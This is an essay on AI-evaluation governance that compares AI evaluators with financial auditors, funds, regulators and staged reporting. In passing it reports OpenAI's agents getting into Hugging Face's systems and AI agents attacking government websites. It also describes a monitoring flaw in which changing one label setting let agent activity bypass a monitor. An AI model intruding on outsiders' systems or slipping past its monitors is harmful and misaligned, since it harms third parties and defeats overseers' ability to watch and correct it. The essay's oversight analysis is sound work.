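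A narrow definition would mostly admit people with ties to the industry. Christiano, who is as well qualified as anyone, used to work at OpenAI and founded the research centre where METR began. He may be the director best able to judge METR's work and also the one most likely to think well of it, much as a CFO may favour his old audit firm. There is little doubt about his independence of mind, though. He wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

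Research on audit committees' standing suggests that even an undoubted expert may not win an argument with a chief executive. Dario Amodei, for example, is both a chief executive and a prominent AI researcher, and few outside directors could contradict him on a technical point with much confidence. Naming an expert to the committee would help more if the committee could also hire staff to support that expert.

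### Harm to people who own no shares

An audit committee protects the shareholders who elect it. A committee that oversees AI safety would also have to protect people and companies that have no vote, such as Hugging Face, which never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

Defenders of boards can reply that harming others exposes a company to lawsuits, lost customers and regulation, so even directors who care only about shareholders would want good evaluators. California's suit against OpenAI supports this argument. The argument is weaker for the largest harms, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the owners' expected loss is at most $15 billion. Directors who considered only the owners' loss would accept far too much risk.

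Both companies have altered their directors' duties partly for this reason, but the new duties may be hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for striking the balance badly, so outsiders harmed by the company can't. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told HeadTopics' source that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. A launch delayed by an evaluator's finding would be a fairly ordinary example.

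### Founders who control the votes

A controlling shareholder may elect the members of the committee that is supposed to check him. Anthropic's seven founders will hold 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the directors whom the trust doesn't. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares the arrangement with those at Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies, which have no equivalent of the trust. Rule 10A-3 wouldn't solve the problem, because its affiliate test can keep a controlling shareholder off the committee but doesn't stop him from electing its members.

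Anthropic in effect answers that founders can protect a safety mission from impatient investors. This could well be true of founders who would rather give up a launch than lose an evaluator. But it relies on the character of seven people, and Congress created Section 301 because it did not want the quality of audits to depend on the character of executives. The trust reduces this reliance as long as it keeps its majority and is willing to use it. If the founders came to dislike an evaluator, the two directors on the safety committee, both of whom the trust elected, would be the first to learn how much the trust protects them.

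### The engineers still hold the keys

An evaluator needs engineers to open accounts, explain the training data and say which records exist, no matter who signs the contract. OpenAI gives assessors checkpoints, source code and conversations with its staff according to what it thinks each evaluation needs. An engineer with a deadline could take two weeks to answer a question that needs an hour, and a director would probably not notice. Audit committees face the same limit under Section 301, because the auditor they appoint still gets the books from the finance department.

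The committee could at least require evaluators to submit a monthly list of every request for access, with the dates of the request and reply and the reason for any refusal. The head of internal audit could chase late replies, a task better suited to a full-time employee than to a director. Apollo will already publish the questions it could not assess, but the committee should hear about them while there is still time to get answers.

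A list would not reveal records that nobody mentioned, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back may be slow to complain. The contract should therefore require the evaluator to report obstruction to the committee, which Andersen failed to do at WorldCom.

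## Should outsiders commission evaluations, and who should receive the results?

A board committee can protect an evaluator from the team that built the model, but its members are directors of the same company. If they all want to launch the model, they may never hire a strict evaluator. Someone outside the company would have less reason to avoid one.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares AI evaluation today with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The comparison fits METR badly, since METR says it takes no money from AI companies. But a developer that pays evaluators nothing can still favour lenient ones when it decides who gets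 access to its models.

### A government institute

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already test models with the developers' permission. They don't compete for developers' business, and a government can show its own testers secrets about weapons that it would not show a nonprofit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that Stein and others recommend private auditors when the risk is low, the information is not very sensitive, and there are many audits to do. By the same reasoning, public bodies should do the most sensitive work.

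Few governments have the staff to commission evaluations. The UK institute reports over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and CAISI has far fewer people, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their evaluation partnership (AFP, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Together that is at least $400 million a year, more than four times the UK institute's budget.

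A government can expand its testing capacity faster by using contractors. In February 2025 Scale AI announced that it would test models using methods it was developing with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argued that governments would find it slow and costly to build their own testing infrastructure. That is plausible, but Scale had a commercial interest in the claim. Under the agreement, developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute, so the government might not have learned which developers failed a test it had helped to write.

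Governments also tend to keep their results to themselves. Brundage and colleagues found that public reporting on government tests was uncommon and limited, and that the UK institute shared the most. Officials have reasons to keep tests concerning weapons secret, but secrecy would also hide a decision to go easy on a company the government favours.

Political control could also work against a company. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. His concern may be justified. But if officials chose the evaluators, a new administration could replace one group with another for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their tests.

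### A regulator that assigns, or a fund that pays

A regulator can commission evaluations without employing testers. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a firm by an independent "skilled person". Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays. Kalkar and colleagues want to adapt this for AI, so that a qualified evaluator who had no part in the original work could examine a disputed finding.

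One proposal for routine evaluations is a compulsory fund, with developers paying fees based on how much evaluation their models need. An administrator independent of the developers and evaluators would invite bids, each with a plan stating the question, the model version and the evidence the bidder would need. The administrator would rule out bidders who lacked the necessary skill or security, then compare the remaining bidders' prices. The developer could object to the winner by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it could not choose a replacement. The fund would pay the evaluator as it completed agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

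Similar funding exists elsewhere. US drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992, and listed companies pay for the body that inspects their auditors. Anthropic has said that money for evaluators "should come from pooled or government sources" in the long term, though it is paying Accenture directly for now. Its support is notable because it would have to contribute. But Anthropic was talking about funding, and developers could still choose their own evaluators even if a pool paid for every evaluation.

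The most practical objection is that bidding could be too slow. By Kalkar and colleagues' figures, the leading developers release a model about every two months, and a round of bids followed by an appeal could take most of that time. The administrator could instead assign an evaluator for a year at a time, though the evaluator would then be somewhat less independent.

The fund would also have to hire from a small, close-knit field. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations specialising in safety evaluation have only a few hundred full-time staff, and Kalkar and colleagues cite a report on how closely evaluators and developers' employees mix. Both groups often have similar ideas about which risks matter, and a new source of money would not change that quickly.

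Developers could capture the fund too, if it depended on their goodwill. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through a separate trust. The trust started with $130 million for six years, and the board relies on Meta to keep topping up the trust. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make contributions to the fund a legal duty. They work for organisations in the evaluation field that might receive some of the money, so they have an interest in the fund's size.

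The Korean and Gujarat cases suggest that outside examiners need checking too. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of the fund for repeating evaluations, and neither the contributors nor the original evaluators could veto a repeat. This may be the most valuable part of their plan. A second team can run the same test on the same saved copy of a model, which is closer to repeating a pollution reading than to valuing a doubtful debt. Results still depend on the tools each team uses, so different scores wouldn't prove that one team had been lenient.

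Repeat evaluations would also be useful if board committees kept choosing the main evaluators. A regulator would need only the power to order a second evaluation, a modest levy to pay for it, and a rule that developers keep a copy of every model an outsider has tested. This seems a better first step than having outsiders appoint every evaluator, because a slow or badly chosen evaluator would do less damage as the second one than as the only one.

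### Insurers and investors

Joshua Ronen proposed that insurers hire financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues consider a similar arrangement for AI and call insurers "natural principals" for auditors. They say that evidence on such arrangements is limited, and they don't recommend a payment model, pending more research. Two of the paper's 48 authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, so some of the idea's supporters have a commercial interest in it.

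Insurers and inspectors have worked together before. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. In response, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*).

Boilers suited this arrangement because a typical explosion did limited damage and the association could learn from each one. An insurer could probably also learn from faulty code or leaked customer data. It would learn much less about an AI system that helps to make a biological weapon, because it would have no past claims to study, and the damage could far exceed any policy. Some insurers want to exclude AI risks altogether, which would leave them no reason to pay anyone to measure those risks. Brundage and colleagues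 urge governments to settle the insurers' requests for these exclusions.

Investors can lose money when a launch is delayed. Brundage and colleagues give them a smaller role, pressing companies to use credible auditors until the law requires it. An investor can do that without choosing the auditor, for example by refusing to buy shares in a developer that has no credible auditor.

### Who should read the report?

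Whoever commissions an evaluation also has to decide who will see the results. For example, a regulator could order a test and let only the developer read the results, or a developer could hire the evaluator and promise the regulator a copy.

Management needs the findings because it can fix the problems they reveal. When METR examined Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents in March 2026, it found a bug that left some of the agents' activity unmonitored. Anthropic fixed the bug in less than 24 hours, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Sending a developer a report on its own model exposes few secrets unless the report contains the evaluator's private test questions. The developer could train its next model on those questions, which would make the test useless.

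A board committee can overrule management on a launch or on money for repairs, and sending it the report adds only a few readers. The main risk is legal, because a court may later order the company to hand over documents it has shared. Lawyers may therefore want the evaluator to put less in writing. A director who has read a serious finding can't claim afterwards that nobody told her, which is a good reason to send it to her but may also lead management to resist.

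A regulator can see whether two developers have the same flaw, which neither developer's board can. Its other powers depend on the law. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A report that a developer fails to monitor a third of its agents would be worrying but would probably not meet that threshold.

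A regulator that held every developer's report would hold a list of their weaknesses, which would make it an attractive target. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that AI agents have attacked government websites this year. The regulator could limit the risk by leaving the most dangerous details on the developer's premises and sending its staff there to read them.

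Publishing the results lets customers, journalists and rival experts check a developer's claims, and lets other developers learn how the evaluator found a weakness. But a full report might reveal an unfixed flaw to attackers or the developer's training methods to rivals, or help someone make a weapon. Readers could also conclude too much from a good result. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the settings the evaluators tested.

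Some findings concern particular outsiders. Hugging Face needed to learn quickly how OpenAI's agents had got into its systems, but it didn't need to know how OpenAI trained them. Kalkar and colleagues would give each affected party the findings about its own system and withhold the other party's secrets. For example, a school that used an AI tutor would learn how the tutor performed with its pupils, but not how the developer had built the underlying model.

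Without such a right, a customer may be unable to answer questions about a system it relies on. Michigan's unemployment agency used software from an outside company, FAST Enterprises, and depended on it for data. When the state's auditor asked for records, the agency could not provide credible and complete data in time.

### Releasing it in stages

Different readers can receive different versions of a report. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. The company could then publish a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair. Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator write the public report, at least every three months. The developer could remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, and the evaluator would say whether any removal affected the conclusions.

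Letting the evaluator write the public version seems better, because a company can mislead readers using only true statements. Suppose the full report finds that a developer's monitors missed a third of its agents' work for three weeks. The company could write that outside experts had reviewed its monitoring and that it had adopted their suggestions. Both statements could be true, but readers would not learn that anything had gone wrong.

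If the company does write the summary, the evaluator needs a right to say that it misleads. METR has already done something close to this. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, which had seen additional nonpublic material, wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic was planning changes to the report, so METR published both its original review and an updated one. METR (2026) also promised a further review if the public version contained other changes that affected its opinion.

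That exchange gave readers an informed second opinion without making the confidential material public. Other reviews have had weaker terms. When METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms, according to Charnock and colleagues. A METR report covering several developers left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

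To use a right to object, an evaluator has to start a public quarrel with a company whose cooperation it needs. If every summary must carry the evaluator's statement that it is fair, the evaluator can decline to sign, and readers will notice that the statement is missing. A developer could adopt both measures. The evaluator could still sign a summary that was slightly too favorable, but a regulator with the full report could compare the two.

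Each stage also needs a deadline. The evaluator might send the full report to the board and the regulator on the same day, and the public version might follow within 60 days, or sooner if the company had fixed the problem. Without a deadline, a company could keep a report in the first stage for as long as it said it was still checking for trade secrets.

### When a company drops its evaluator

A company that changes auditors has to disclose it in a public filing. An AI equivalent would have to cover more than dismissal, because a developer can get rid of an evaluator without ending the contract. It could cut off access to the newest model, reduce the computing power for tests or ask for a different lead researcher. Asking for a different lead researcher would be much like moving Carl Bass off the Enron account.

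A legislature could require the largest developers to report any of these changes to a public register, whether or not their shares were listed. The law would have to define which evaluations counted, or companies could avoid reporting by calling an evaluation a consultancy project. It would also have to let the evaluator reply in public despite any confidentiality agreement.

A contract can do part of this without a new law. It could let either side announce that the work had ended and explain why, and preserve the evaluator's right to publish its existing findings. Charnock and colleagues discuss a weaker option, an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings but still require it to disclose the purpose and dates of the review. They think this might persuade reluctant developers to take part but would hide the worst results.

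A small nonprofit has a hard time enforcing a contract against a very rich company. Regular publication would help. If an evaluator had promised a report every three months and none appeared, journalists would ask why, even if the company had persuaded the evaluator to say nothing.

### When the board does not act

An auditor's warning about an illegal act can go from the board to the SEC, and Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar sequence for AI. The evaluator would report first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body if the problem remained, and in exceptional cases to the government. METR's public account of its work at Anthropic describes no such procedure, though Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings.

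An illegal act triggers the auditors' duty, but much of what worries an AI evaluator is legal. For evaluators, the trigger could instead be a breach of the developer's own published safety policy. If an evaluator found that a model had crossed a limit in the policy, and the board let people go on using it without the required safeguards, the evaluator would have to tell the government. A company could rewrite its policy in vaguer terms, so the law would eventually need limits of its own.

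The law would also have to name an agency with the staff to understand the report and the power to act on it. It would have to protect evaluators from lawsuits, as it protects auditors, and punish evaluators who kept quiet. It would also have to protect employees who help an evaluator. After the disputed dismissals at OpenAI this autumn, staff there may already be slower to answer an evaluator's questions.

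A contract could name the agency in an exception to the confidentiality terms, bar the developer from suing over good-faith reports, and let the evaluator call the committee's chair directly. It couldn't stop other people from suing or require the agency to respond.

A duty to go to the government might also make developers more careful about what they let evaluators see. Charnock and colleagues expect that such a duty would make developers less willing to host evaluators voluntarily, and that it will be hard to establish while hosting remains voluntary. A company that agreed to it alone would take a risk that its rivals avoided. This is a good argument for a law that applies to all developers and, until one exists, for at least a right to escalate in each contract.

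### One finding, two routes

During its work at Anthropic, METR also found that some monitoring covered only activity that the company's systems had labelled as coming from its coding agent, Claude Code. Changing one setting removed the label, and the agent's work then bypassed the monitor. Suppose an evaluator finds the same flaw at another developer just before a launch. Engineers can fix it in a day, but nobody knows whether any agents bypassed the monitor over the past three months, and checking the old logs would take twenty engineers two weeks.

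The table follows the finding through two arrangements and shows who could delay or bury it at each step.

| Step | Management hires the evaluator and receives the report | The board committee hires the evaluator and a regulator gets a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | The head of safety could leave monitoring out. | The committee decides, but staff could leave a system off the list they give it. |
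| Getting the records | Engineers could stall, and only their managers would know. | Engineers could still stall, but the evaluator reports delays to the committee. |
| Checking the draft | Management could dispute the facts for months. | Management has ten working days. The report then goes to the committee and the regulator, with any objections attached. |
| Deciding about the old logs | The head of safety or the chief executive could decide not to check them. | The committee could wait until its next meeting, and the regulator could leave its copy unread. |
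| Telling the public | The company could mention only that a review had led to improvements. | The company could write the same summary, but the evaluator could refuse to sign it. |
| Renewing the contract | The company could let it lapse without giving a reason. | The committee could let it lapse, but it would have to give public notice. |

When management hires the evaluator, one person can bury the finding at almost every step, even without being dishonest. The head of safety, for example, might sincerely believe that no agent had used the gap the evaluator found, and that twenty engineers had more urgent work. Nobody else would have the information to disagree with her.

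The other arrangement could delay the finding at more points, since a committee, a regulator and their lawyers all have to read it. But the finding would be suppressed only if the committee and the regulator both chose not to pursue it and the evaluator signed a summary that left it out. That could happen if the regulator had three staff, or if the politicians overseeing it wanted the launch as much as the company did.

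The delay matters less if the evaluator can tell the engineers about the flaw the same day, so they can fix it while the committee is still reading, as Anthropic did with its bug. The contract should explicitly allow this, because a cautious lawyer might otherwise tell the evaluator to speak to nobody until the report is final.

The directors or the regulator would still have to ask about the old logs. The regulator could publish, every few months, how many reports it had received and how many it had not yet answered, which would make its own neglect easier to notice. These counts would reveal nothing about any model, but would give the committee's members some idea of whether anyone else was reading the reports.
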